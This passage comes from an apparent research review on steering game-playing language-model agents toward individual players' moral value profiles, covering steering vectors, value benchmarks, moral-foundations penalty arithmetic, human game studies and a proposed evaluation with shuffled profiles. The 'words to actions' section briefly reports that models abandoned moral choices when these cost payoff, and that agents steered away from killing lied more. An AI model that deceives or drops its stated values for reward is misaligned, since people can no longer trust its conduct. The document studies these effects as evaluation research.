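Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the model towards one value at a time and tested it on the other 19. With vectors made from differences in activations, compatible values scored above average and opposing values below, while the optimised vectors showed almost no pattern. These scores are relative, because the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average ease of moving each value. An opposing value with a negative score may therefore still have risen. For example, if steering towards benevolence adds 8 points to universalism and 2 to power, and the average gain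 is 5, universalism scores +3 and power −3.

Some of the structure may also come from the training examples, because annotators often marked one argument with several values. In a test that favoured examples with a single value, the correlations were lower but still significant.

The results for instruction-tuned models are the most discouraging for game-playing agents, because almost all agents have had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. This training halves the correlation for the average-difference method. Larger models did better within each family, so the structure may be stronger in current models, but the researchers tested none above 32 billion parameters.

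### Whether a value can be set to a chosen strength

Most people care about power to some degree, so a profile has to express how much. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested whether models can follow instructions about how strongly to hold a value. Ten models answered questions as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. The experiment covered 32 values and 500 questions.

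A judge model measures how strongly an answer expresses a value by ranking the answer among five reference texts of known strength. It does this three times, and the program converts the rankings to a score from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues chose rankings because direct ratings were unstable. When several models rated the same texts, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Rankings reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

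The results depended heavily on the model. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash expressed a value much more or much less strongly when prompted to. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to their usual answers on benevolence and universalism even when the prompt told them to reject these values strongly. A player who wants a ruthless agent would therefore get one only from some models. Across models, conformity hardly changed, and hedonism was easier to raise than to lower. Security mostly went down because the models already expressed it strongly.

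Mixed profiles were harder. Kim and colleagues gave the models five values at once, telling them to value one strongly and two slightly, and to reject one slightly and one strongly. The strongly valued one dominated the answers. The rejected values mostly became weaker without turning negative. A value could even fall when the prompt asked for slightly more of it, as conformity sometimes did when universalism was at the top.

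The scores also can't show how a model weighs one value against another, because each value has its own scale. A score of 5 for both benevolence and power does not mean the two matter equally. A game-playing agent needs this comparison when feeding a prisoner means disobeying a guard.

### From words to actions

Most of these tests measure what models write, but several studies have found that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the stated values of six models with the actions they chose in various cultural and social settings, and found large gaps. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that asking a model to reason about its values first doesn't close the gap. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. Money or points can also widen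 the gap. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games set in moral contexts, and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so reduced their payoff.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives models 4,335 tasks to carry out with software tools in 394 simulated environments. Each task puts two values in conflict without naming them, so the agent reveals its priorities through what it looks up, considers and does. Psychologists checked two reference solutions for every task, one for each value. A judge model compares the agent's actions with a list of expected behaviours and scores how well those actions fit each value.

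When Dong and colleagues turned the same items into multiple-choice questions, four models showed clearly different priorities than they had as agents. Agents' priorities may also differ from those a questionnaire would suggest. Without a value prompt, GPT-4o gave benevolence its second-highest score of the ten values in Zhang and colleagues' test, but benevolence was among the three lowest values in the actions of the 14 newer models in Agent-ValueBench. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and tests differ.

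An agent's values can also depend on its *harness*, the software that supplies its tools and working instructions and passes results back to it. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and compared the scores for each value. In 74% of 93 comparisons, the choice of harness changed a score by more than one point, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of ten values in a simple harness and second in one called OpenClaw. Anyone who tunes an agent's values in one harness should check them again before using another.

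### Reordering five moral foundations

Dong and colleagues also tried to set the agents' priorities. They gave each of the three models a target order for the five moral foundations that was as different as possible from its usual one. They put the target either in the prompt, using the simple harness, or in a *skill*, a set of instructions built into one of the other three. Then they counted how many foundations ended up in exactly the right place:

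| Model | Target in the prompt | Target in a skill, best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The figures for Claude follow from the averages and the researchers' descriptions of the other two models. A random ordering of the five foundations would put one in the right place on average, so 1.3 is a poor result. But it understates the prompts' effect because it counts only exact matches. For example, GPT-5.4's prompt raised care from fifth place to second when the target was first.

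Dong and colleagues conclude that skills steer agents more deeply than prompts. The GPT-5.4 results support this, but the comparison favours skills, because the skill result could come from any of three harnesses and the prompt result from only one. The harness also changes an agent's values, so some of the improvement may come from the harness rather than the skill. Testing the same prompt in all four harnesses would have separated the two effects. Claude's count was the same with a skill as with a prompt, although the skill raised its purity score from 3.50 to 9.17, while the prompt left that score unchanged at 6.11.

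A skill is still a set of written instructions, so the best of these results are encouraging for agents that take a value profile as text. GPT-5.4 rearranged all five priorities without retraining, in tasks that never mentioned them. But nobody could have predicted from the prompt alone which model would do this, or in which harness.

### Playing a character

One objection to value prompts is that they lead the agent to act out a stereotype instead of weighing things as the player would. For example, if a player cares about power slightly more than most people do, an agent told to value power may imitate the tyrants and schemers in its training text and start robbing people, which the player would never want.

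Some evidence supports this. In Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire, GPT-4o scored at least 5.89 out of 6 on every value they raised and at most 1.27 on every value they lowered. Few real people answer that way. But their prompts didn't ask for moderation, so the experiment can't show what a moderate profile would produce. The *VALUEFLOW* results are more worrying because those prompts did ask for a mixture, and the strongest value still largely dominated.

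The agents in the community behaved in some surprising ways, but this doesn't settle whether they were acting out stereotypes. Raising power went with more betrayal but also with somewhat more cooperation, and raising tradition went with much more cooperation. Stereotypes could still explain these results, because tyrants in fiction often make alliances, and a stereotype can have surprising consequences when 25 agents act it out together.

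It is more useful to compare the model with people who actually hold the values, as Kim and colleagues did for survey answers. They built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the survey data, then had models predict each group's most common answers. For comparison, they also prompted the models with only the group's name, which leaves a model little besides stereotypes to work with. The value profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. A profile evidently carries some information that a group's name doesn't, but the gains are small, and for some groups the name worked better.

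*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns to either end the game and keep the larger share of a pot, or pass and let the pot grow. An earlier experiment had recorded how people played the game and measured how much weight each of them gave to another person's welfare relative to their own. When the researchers put these profiles into the models' prompts, the models played more like the people.

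This is the right kind of evidence against the stereotype objection, since the profiles come from real players and the test measures what the models do. But the comparison combines all the profiles into one distribution of outcomes. If the models played generous people as too generous and selfish people as too selfish, the errors could cancel out. Comparing each profile's games with those of the people it came from would show whether this happened.

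## When two value profiles choose different actions

Sagar's liberal and conservative agents behaved much alike. Either the weights had too little effect on the agents, or the best action is the same under both profiles in nearly every scene. Because the agents use a simple formula, we can work out in which scenes they should choose different actions. We did the calculations below ourselves, using the published weights and the penalty strength of 10.

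### When the gain lies between two penalties

Suppose an agent can take action a or action b. Its value profile w gives each action a moral penalty c, which the agent subtracts from the Q-value. If it always takes the action with the higher total, it picks a when

Q(a) − Q(b) > c_w(a) − c_w(b).

The left side is what a gains in the game compared with b, and the right side is how much worse a is by this profile's standards. Two agents with the same Q-values have the same left side, so they pick different actions only if the gain lies between their two right sides.

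When the choice is between an act labelled Harm and a harmless alternative, the penalty for the harmful act is 2.62 for the liberal agent and 1.95 for the conservative agent. The two agents choose differently only if the harmful act gains between 1.95 and 2.62 more than the alternative, in which case the conservative agent does harm and the liberal agent refrains. Both would refrain at a gain of 1 and do harm at a gain of 5. The range is 0.67 wide, ten times the difference between the two care weights. Doubling the penalty strength would double the width but also move the range to between 3.90 and 5.24, where there may be fewer choices.

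Many choices in these games fall far outside the range where two profiles would choose different actions. Climbing into the kitchen in Zork I earns 10 points, so if the Q-values reflect that, both agents will break in. An act that violates all five foundations gets the full penalty of 10 under every profile, so it could never make two profiles choose differently, even though it would presumably be among the worst in the game.

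The condition assumes that the agents have the same Q-values, as they would if one trained policy were steered in two directions. Sagar trained each agent separately, so their Q-values also differ by chance.

### A choice between two wrongs

A *contested state* is a situation in which two value profiles rank the available actions differently. When one option is harmful and the other is harmless, the profiles disagree only if the harmful option's gain in the game outweighs the harm under one profile but not the other. If neither option offers an advantage in the game, both agents prefer the harmless one, provided the harm is a single violation to which both profiles give some weight.

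Two value profiles disagree more easily when every option goes against some moral value. Psychology of Games' *Nudging Moral Choices in Games* (2018) suggests that designers make players choose, for example, between obeying a legitimate authority and meeting a family obligation, or between contaminating their own body and helping someone.

Suppose a guard orders the player to beat a prisoner. Obeying is Harm, refusing is Subversion, and the two are worth the same in the game. For the liberal agent, harm costs 2.62 and subversion 1.74, so it prefers to refuse. For the conservative agent, the costs are 1.95 and 2.15, so it prefers to obey. With the softmax rule, these preferences become probabilities:

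liberal agent refuses: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.88)) = 0.71

conservative agent obeys: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.20)) = 0.55.

The liberal agent therefore beats the prisoner 29% of the time, and the conservative agent does so 55% of the time. The conservative agent's preference is so weak that we would learn almost nothing about its values from watching it make this choice once or twice.

The next table gives the probability of harm as the harmful option becomes more profitable:

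| Game value gained by doing harm | Liberal, harmless alternative | Conservative, harmless alternative | Liberal, alternative is subversion | Conservative, alternative is subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 12% | 29% | 55% |
| 2.3 | 42% | 59% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 | 92% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two profiles differ most, by 26 percentage points, when the agent chooses between two wrongs with no game points at stake. A gain of only 5 game points is enough to hide most of the difference between the profiles.

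The five foundations form ten pairs, and the liberal and conservative profiles rank only four of them differently, those that set care or fairness against loyalty or authority. Both profiles put sanctity last, so when the agents must choose between degrading a corpse and stealing, with equal game value, both lean towards degrading the corpse.

The agent also needs both commands on its list. If the language model that proposes commands never proposes refusing the guard, both agents will obey. We don't know how often the five games offer such a choice. Subversion makes up 11.2% of the labels in The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy but only 2.6% in Zork III, so the first game looks more promising. However, each label describes a single act, not the alternatives available. Scenes that force a choice between two vices may be more common in MACHIAVELLI, where agents steered away from killing tended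 to lie more.

Labels can also change the result more than the weights do. Suppose the labeller marks obeying the guard as upholding authority as well as Harm. Each agent then gets a bonus for obeying on top of its penalty for refusing. With this change, the liberal agent beats the prisoner 70% of the time and the conservative agent 91%. This kind of error is plausible, because Sagar found that the language model sometimes labelled the player as respecting authority when guards had only hurt the player.

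### One early choice can lead to different games

One disagreement affects everything the agents see afterwards. Suppose refusing the guard leads to a vault with four things to steal, while obeying leads to an empty courtyard. Each theft adds 2.3 in game value but counts as Cheating, which carries a penalty of 2.73 for the liberal agent and 1.98 for the conservative agent. Inside the vault, the liberal agent takes each item 39% of the time and the conservative agent 58%.

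But the liberal agent enters the vault in 71% of games and the conservative agent in only 45%. Although the liberal agent cares more about fairness and steals less at each opportunity, it commits more thefts per game on average (1.11 versus 1.04) because it refused to beat a prisoner.

Something similar may have happened in Sagar's experiment, where the liberal and conservative agents' Cheating totals both jumped about 1,800 steps into training. Per-game totals can't show whether an agent cheats readily or has found more to steal.

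### Do moral scores predict how people play?

Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people to judge wrongdoing, while other researchers have tested whether questionnaire scores predict what people choose in a game. The results show how much a handful of scores can explain about those choices. They don't settle what an agent should do, since someone might want an agent that behaves better than they do.

Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel built a game for this purpose for *Gut or Game?* (2012). They found that players committed fewer violations of the foundations that mattered most to them, according to a summary in *It's Double Edged*. Dogruel, Joeckel and Bowman (2012), in *Elderly people and morality in virtual worlds*, used the game with 54 Germans and 62 Americans, aged 67 on average. (*Gut or Game?* also included older Germans and Americans, possibly the same people, so the two papers may not be independent.)

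In the game, the player visits six of a professor's former students to collect photo albums for a party. Five of them each describe a plan that violates one of the moral foundations, and the player tells them whether to go ahead. Sixteen percent of players approved the plan that violated their highest-scoring foundation, while 56% approved the one that violated their lowest-scoring foundation.

Differences between the scenes could explain nearly all of this apparently large effect. Only 17% of players approved the harmful plan and 7% the unfair one, compared with 47% to 55% for the other three. Care and fairness also had the highest average scores in both countries, so they were probably the top foundations for most players. If players' own scores had no influence, someone with care or fairness at the top would still approve that violation about 12% of the time, and someone with one of the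 other three at the bottom would approve that violation about 51% of the time. That gap of 39 percentage points is close to the 40 that Dogruel and colleagues found.

It is more informative to compare different people in the same scene. The country averages allow a rough version of this:

| Foundation | German score | American score | Germans who approved the violation | Americans who approved the violation |
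|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.2 | 4.9 | 25% | 10% |
| Fairness | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9% | 5% |
| Loyalty | 4.1 | 4.3 | 67% | 45% |
| Authority | 3.7 | 4.5 | 72% | 34% |
| Sanctity | 3.8 | 4.0 | 65% | 32% |

The Germans scored higher on care than the Americans but approved the harmful plan more than twice as often. If we divide each score by its country's total, as Sagar does, a German agent gets a care weight of 0.24 and an American agent 0.22. The German agent would therefore avoid harm slightly more, the opposite of what the people did. The Germans approved more violations in every scene, which suggests that the countries differed in something besides the order of their values. Dogruel and colleagues have no firm explanation but mention that the groups may have differed in their attitudes to technology or experience with it.

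Later studies have mixed results. Tamborini and colleagues (2018) tested 186 players, and Tampere University's *Moral Judgements in Play* reports that scores for fairness and purity did not predict the matching choices. Players who scored low on fairness still didn't steal from children, and those who scored low on purity still didn't swim in vile water. They may have expected the game to punish the theft, or thought that the water would hurt them. If so, doing wrong had a negative gain under our condition, and players would avoid it whatever their weights.

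Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019), in *(A)morally Demanding Game?*, made a new game with six scenes, adding one about liberty, and analysed the choices of 101 students. Whether a foundation was among a student's highest or lowest did not significantly predict the choice in the matching scene. We can measure these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Recalculated from the published test statistics, the values run from 0.04 for loyalty to 0.21 for care. (The published table appears to swap the values for loyalty and sanctity.)

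Hodge and colleagues also tried to predict how many of the six values each student would uphold. The questionnaire scores together explained about 5% of the variation. That model was not statistically significant, although care had a noticeable effect within it (standardised coefficient 0.32). The students' gaming habits explained about 30%. Those who said they usually play evil characters made more immoral choices here too.

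Two studies of commercial games give more support to questionnaires. In *Mirrored Morality* (2012), Weaver and Lewis recorded 75 people playing the first act of the role-playing game Fallout 3 and found that the questionnaire predicted differences in their decisions. In *It's Double Edged*, Boyan, Grizzard and Bowman asked members of an online forum how they had played the Mass Effect games. In their data, care, fairness and sanctity scores all correlated with the players' decisions, but only care predicted them. Because the players described their own decisions, someone who likes to think of themselves as caring may have given a caring answer to both sets of questions.

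Care is the most promising predictor in these studies, but its effect seems modest, perhaps partly because of the scenes chosen. Dogruel and colleagues tested their scenarios beforehand to make sure that each violated only one foundation. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also excludes choices between two wrongs, which should distinguish people best. In Hodge and colleagues' game, 96% of the students refused to do harm. Only about four chose otherwise, far too few to show what kind of person does harm.

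Players often make moral choices in games. In *Kill or Spare*, 101 people played part of Detroit: Become Human, a story game about androids, and faced up to 13 moral decisions. They generally chose the moral option, even when the researchers had presented their character as immoral. The game might still reveal differences between the liberal and conservative profiles, which rank harm and authority differently. In *Moral Minds in Gaming*, Holl and Melzer (2021) classified 73% of the game's decisions as morally relevant and found that situations involving harm or authority were especially common. Scenes that set one against the other would be a good place to look for disagreement.

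People may also act differently from how they judge, a more general problem with questionnaires that better scenes would not fix. *Simulating Moral Actions* studied dilemmas in which someone can use physical force against one person for the greater good. Participants who acted in a simulation used force 54% of the time. When people answered questions instead, they called the act right 33% of the time and said they would do it 41% of the time. An agent built from either answer would use force less often than people did in the simulation. It is not clear that the agent should match what they did, since people may regret how they act under pressure.

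### Different weights or different meanings

Even a perfect test of the weights would miss disagreements about what counts as harm. Suppose two people both have a care weight of 0.262, and the agent can smash a walking skeleton. One thinks this harms the skeleton, and the other thinks a skeleton can't be harmed. The penalty for the act should be 2.62 for the first person and 0 for the second. This difference is almost four times as large as the one between Sagar's liberal and conservative profiles, and no care weight can represent it. If we lowered the second person's care weight to 0, their agent would smash the skeleton, but it would also get no care penalty for harming people.

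Sagar's language model sometimes labelled damage to a skeleton as Harm and sometimes did not label it. Even a consistent labeller would have to use one answer for everybody. To serve both people, the agent would need separate labels for each person, or finer categories such as harm to people, animals and the undead, each with its own weight. Finer categories would not help much with authority. Two people may respect authority equally but disagree about whether a particular guard has any, because one thinks the guard's order is legitimate and the other thinks the guard is a tyrant's thug.

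A third disagreement is about whether an act in a game counts morally at all. In *Moral Choice in Video Games*, Shafer (2012) found that players' choices were strongly related to whether they reasoned morally or had disengaged from the moral side of the game. Players who chose good and players who chose evil enjoyed the game equally. Krcmar and Cingel asked people to think aloud while playing Fallout 3, and classified 54% of their reasons as moral and the rest as strategic.

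Two people with the same moral scores can play very differently if one sees a lizard in the game as a victim and the other sees it as an obstacle. The second player might be kind to real lizards. Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality* describes an experiment with The Great Fire, a game in which players face ethical dilemmas. About 10% of players tended to make any decision that might help them win. We can learn little from their behaviour in the game about how they weigh care against authority elsewhere.

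Some evidence counters the worry that players' choices in a game may not reflect their real morals. *Design Bioethics* reviews several studies in which most players said they had decided as they would in real life. Perhaps most people bring their morals into a game, at least the first time. Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012) suggests that players begin with their real-life morals but may later see the game as just a game and play to win.

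Replacing Sagar's fixed factor of 10 with a separate penalty strength for each person would help with some of this. A strength of 0 would suit a player for whom nothing in the game counts, and a low setting might suit someone who takes the game only half seriously. But one number can't represent a player who readily shoots soldiers but would never hurt a child in the same game. The right setting may also change for the same player. In focus groups described in the dissertation *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, frequent players said they choose between playing for fun and playing for meaning, depending on their mood. An agent serving one of these players would have to ask each time which kind of game they wanted.

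## How adaptability is measured

The experiments with adaptable agents score success in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) offers a definition that most of these experiments could share. It distinguishes three ways for one AI system to serve people with different values. The system can present every reasonable answer, give each answer as often as a population would, or faithfully reflect a given value or perspective in its responses. A game-playing agent needs the third kind, called *steerable pluralism*, because it has to settle on one action for one person.

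They also state a condition that a benchmark could check. Let f be one person's way of scoring an agent's play. A system is steerable to a set of such scorings if, for every f and f′ in the set,

f(agent steered to f) ≥ f(agent steered to f′).

The animal lover must rate their own agent at least as highly as the agent of the player who wants points for the lizard, and that player must rate their own agent at least as highly as the animal lover's. Each comparison uses one person's scores for both agents, so strict scoring doesn't skew the result.

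An agent that ignores its instructions can still meet this condition, because it plays the same way for everyone and so makes the two sides equal. In a useful test, the left side has to be clearly larger than the right. It also has to be large in absolute terms, since two agents that play badly can each suit their own player slightly better than the other agent does. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding up every person's score for their own agent, which rewards good play. But where people mostly want the same things, an agent that ignores its instructions can still get a high total, so a test needs both the total and the difference between the two sides.

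Measuring whether an agent adapts faithfully requires checking why it acts as well as what it does. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models on organisational decisions. In one domain, models had similar output accuracy despite very different scores for following the intended decision process. Similarly, an agent in a game might spare a prisoner because its player cares about harm, or because killing prisoners earns no points. We can tell which only from scenes where the two reasons lead to different actions.

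### Five measures in use

| Measure | What it assumes | What could raise it without adaptation | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation: people rate their own agent and other people's | Raters are fair and see a representative sample of play | Leniency towards one's own agent, or an agent that remembers which commands its trainer disliked | HuMAL |
| Order of the weights: the agent with the highest weight on a value violates it least | The labels are right, and the agents meet similar scenes | Chance, or label errors that affect both the steering and the score | Patronus (Sagar) |
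| Distance from the best policy for each profile | The rewards and weights capture what people want | Good policies that go to the wrong people | SVSL-P (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) |
| Change in one labelled vice | Everyone means the same thing by the label | Weaker play that reaches fewer tempting scenes | Steering in MACHIAVELLI (Mujtaba and colleagues) |
| Questionnaire scores | Answers predict actions | A model that repeats its prompt | Simulated communities (Zhang and colleagues) |

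Only cross-evaluation directly compares a person's own agent with other people's agents, as the definition requires. But the HuMAL result came from four people, too few for a permutation test to give more than borderline evidence.

Maximum utility loss measures distance from the best policy. It shows whether the set of learned policies contains a good one for each profile, but not whether the agent uses that policy when it receives the profile. If a programming error gave every group of firefighters another group's policy, the utility loss would not change.

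The same is true of the *hypervolume*, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report. This is the size of the region of value totals that at least one learned policy equals or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. When only the groups' policies are counted, SVSL-P reached a hypervolume of 38.8 in the firefighter task and PbMORL reached 31.4, compared with 40.5 for an agent trained on the true rewards. In the car grid, PbMORL was slightly ahead on hypervolume and slightly behind on utility loss, so the choice between these two measures can change which method looks better. Scoring each group's own policy by that group's true weights would fix the shortcoming that both measures share.

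Questionnaires have a similar weakness, because researchers often put the answers into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' consistency scores were no better than those from random movement. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its simulated populations of value-prompted models reproduced Schwartz's circle on a questionnaire, and they matched human correlations better when the populations followed human data. But if the profiles in the prompts already pair power with achievement, as people's profiles tend to, a model that only repeats its prompt will reproduce that pairing.

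### Whose labels are correct

Several of these measures need labels for which acts are wrong, and people disagree about the labels. The crowdworkers who re-annotated Jiminy Cricket scenes for Ammanabrolu and colleagues exactly matched the original labels only 24% of the time.

The scenes came from playthroughs by an agent that follows the winning route. Workers first played a short tutorial game. They then read the game's premise and the recent moves, summarised what had happened, and decided whether the actions had any moral significance. If so, they chose from four categories (good or bad, for the player or for others) and rated the severity of each one they chose from 1 to 3. The instructions repeated the original annotators' examples for every level but told workers that "there is no right or wrong answer."

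Agreement fell as the marks became more detailed:

| What has to match | Worker and original mark | Two workers | Two workers, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 67% | 83% | 76% |
| Good or bad, and for whom | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Good or bad, for whom, and severity | 24% | 35% | 22% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the published values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the full mark, alpha is 0.17 and the workers disagreed 65% of the time, so chance disagreement would be 0.65/0.83, or 78%. This assumes that alpha uses the same rule as the percentages, which count two workers as agreeing if their answers overlap. If it does, even the 83% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of it would be expected by chance.

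Low agreement with the original annotations doesn't necessarily mean that a worker has different values. The original annotators worked from the source code and marked breaking into a house as bad whatever the circumstances, whereas the workers read the story leading up to the break-in. A worker could share the annotators' values and still think the break-in was fine. Others may have read carelessly or understood "moderately bad" differently.

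Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by scoring their agents only on whether acts were good or bad, ignoring how severe the acts were and whom they affected. This is reasonable if each scene has one correct rating. Each person's rating is then the correct one plus an error, which researchers can reduce by averaging more ratings or dropping the details on which people disagree most.

For personal values, the same steps remove the differences between people that the agent is supposed to learn. Suppose half of all players think that taking the lantern in Zork is a serious theft, and the other half think it is not wrong at all. The average label is "mildly wrong", which neither half believes. Sorensen and colleagues point out that training language models on average preferences likewise treats the variation between people as noise when it is signal.

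### Asking the same person twice

In practice, disagreement between people's ratings reflects both differences in their values and noise. We need a second rating from the same person to tell how much is noise.

Suppose each player has a settled view of every scene, either objecting or not, and gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time. A player who sees a scene twice will then give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two players who share a view also agree 82% of the time, and two with opposite views agree 18% of the time. If different players agree on 60% of scenes, the share s on which they have the same view follows from

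0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.60,

which gives s = 0.66. They really do disagree about a third of the scenes. If players repeated their own answers only 60% of the time, however, mistakes alone could explain all of the disagreement between them.

The same reasoning applies to the full marks, on which two workers agreed 35% of the time. If workers would repeat their own marks about 35% of the time, the study is no evidence that their values differ. If they would repeat them 90% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects real differences between workers. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report no repeat ratings, and HuMAL's training data can't provide them because the agent never asks twice about the same command in the same context.

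Repeat ratings would also show the highest score an agent could reach. In the example, an agent that knew all of a player's settled views would still match only 90% of that player's individual ratings, so 88% would be close to the maximum.

The second rating should come a week or two later, among new scenes, so that people don't just remember their first answer. Some people will have changed their minds in the meantime, and the calculation will count this as noise. The opposite error is also possible, since someone who misunderstands the scale the same way both times will look like a person with unusual values. Asking people to write down their reasons would help catch this. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked their workers to explain their answers, so some of the evidence may already exist.

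### Choosing the answer that fits a target

Outside games, some researchers test models on choices that people with different values would make differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used 62 scenarios about medical triage, the decision about whom to treat first. Each scenario tests one of six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion or sticking to protocol, and offers choices that are high or low in it. The researchers tell the model which level to aim for. *Alignment accuracy* is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks a choice with the target level, averaged over the attributes.

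| Model and method | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, no target | 60.6% | 39.4% | 50.0% |
| Falcon 7B, target in prompt | 58.3% | 38.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, no target | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, target in prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, target in prompt, with voting | 83.0% | 86.4% | 84.7% |

The voting method prompts the model five times to aim high and five times to aim low. For a high target, it adds the first five votes and subtracts the other five.

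Testing both targets is a good design because a choice that is right for one target is wrong for the other. A model that ignores the target averages 50%, however sensible its choices are. With the target in the prompt, Falcon averaged 48.5%, which shows that the prompt did nothing useful. Its score on high targets alone, 58.3%, could have suggested modest success.

The test is also easy because the people who wrote the scenarios labelled the choices themselves and tried to make the labels obvious. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model can apply a definition. The average also counts sticking to protocol, which has three scenarios, as much as utilitarianism, which has 21.

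Adams and colleagues made the targets much harder. Their moral test uses 336 questions from Reddit, each with two or more chatbot answers, and labels every answer from 0 to 1 on six moral foundations. The right answer is the one whose labels are closest to the target profile, leaving out ties. A second test, HelpSteer2, does the same for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers compared putting the target in the prompt with their own method, which has the model score each answer and then picks the closest match:

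| Test and model | Target in prompt | Scoring and matching |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral foundations, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Without a target, the models did about as well as random choice and leaned towards answers with high labels. Models with the target in the prompt still struggled when the target was low on everything.

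A model more than twenty times larger gained 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 with the scoring method but less than one point on the moral test. This may be partly because the moral labels remove disagreements between annotators, which a better model can't recover. Three crowdworkers annotated each answer, and the researchers added up their judgements so that conflicting ones would cancel out. If one worker thinks an answer upholds authority, another thinks it violates authority and the third sees no connection, the label is 0.5, the same as for an answer that has nothing to do with authority.

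The distance rule also models people's preferences oddly. If someone's target for care is 0.5, the rule ranks a moderately caring answer above a very caring one, even when the two are otherwise identical. Most people who care moderately about kindness would presumably still choose the kinder answer in that case.

The rule also affects the accuracy figures. Suppose two answers differ only in care, with labels of 0.5 and 1. The seven possible targets run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and five of them are closer to the blander answer, labelled 0.5. A model that always picked the blander answer would therefore be right for 71% of targets, regardless of the target it was given. Nobody knows how much this contributes to the published figures. Scoring the answers chosen for one target against a different target would reveal it, but comparing the figures with random choice doesn't.

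### A test with shuffled profiles

The same check would work for game-playing agents and, with a few other precautions, would give much better evidence than any of the five measures has so far.

The test requires one policy that takes a value profile as input and receives no further training during the test. A dozen real people write their profiles in whatever form the policy accepts. The researchers take scenes from games not used to build the policy and ask each person which available action they would want the agent to take. Each person answers twice, some time apart, before seeing any agent play.

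These answers identify the contested states for any two people, which are the scenes where each person gave the same answer both times but the two people disagreed. Using the profiles' weights instead would be easier, but it would assume that the weights describe the people correctly, which the test is partly meant to check.

Next, the agent plays the same saved scenes with each person's profile, repeating each scene with several random seeds. Free play would be less informative because one early choice can lead two agents into different parts of a game. Some longer stretches of play are still worth adding, since an action that looks harmless can lead to an outcome the player would hate. People should rate these stretches without knowing whose profile the agent had. A language model would be cheaper than human raters but less stable. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, direct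 ratings changed by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and scores based on rankings changed by 2.3.

Finally, the researchers give the agent the wrong person's profile and score it again. Here is an invented example with two players, Ana and Ben, and 100 scenes with two actions each. Ana and Ben want the same action in 80 scenes and different actions in 20. The table shows how many of a player's choices each agent matches, which in this example is the same for Ana and Ben:

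| Agent and profile | 80 agreed scenes | 20 contested scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, no profile | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Agent 1, player's own profile | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Agent 1, other player's profile | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Agent 2, player's own profile | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Agent 2, other player's profile | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Agent 1 improves from 70 to 86 when given a profile and Agent 2 from 70 to 88, so this comparison alone would make both look adaptable. But Agent 1 does just as well for Ana with Ben's profile, perhaps because any text about values makes it behave more decently, which both players like. Agent 2 loses 12 points when the profiles are swapped, all in the contested scenes.

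With more people, the researchers can shuffle the profiles many times and count how often a wrong assignment does as well as the right one. They should also test a single profile that averages everyone's. If the average is a less noisy description of what nearly everyone wants, an agent could do better with Ana's profile than with Ben's, and better still with the average. The agent would then be responding to the profiles, even though a personal profile isn't the best choice for Ana.

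The number of scenes this takes depends on how strongly the profiles affect the agent. Under Sagar's formula, the liberal agent obeys a guard's order to beat a prisoner 29% of the time, and the conservative agent obeys 55% of the time. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% threshold, requires about 55 contested choices with each profile. Some of these could come from repeated runs, but those would reveal little about how the agent behaves in other scenes. If one scene in five is contested, as for Ana and Ben, 55 contested scenes would require about 275 scenes. Each person would then give about 550 answers, roughly half as many as HuMAL's participants gave to train their agents in a single game.
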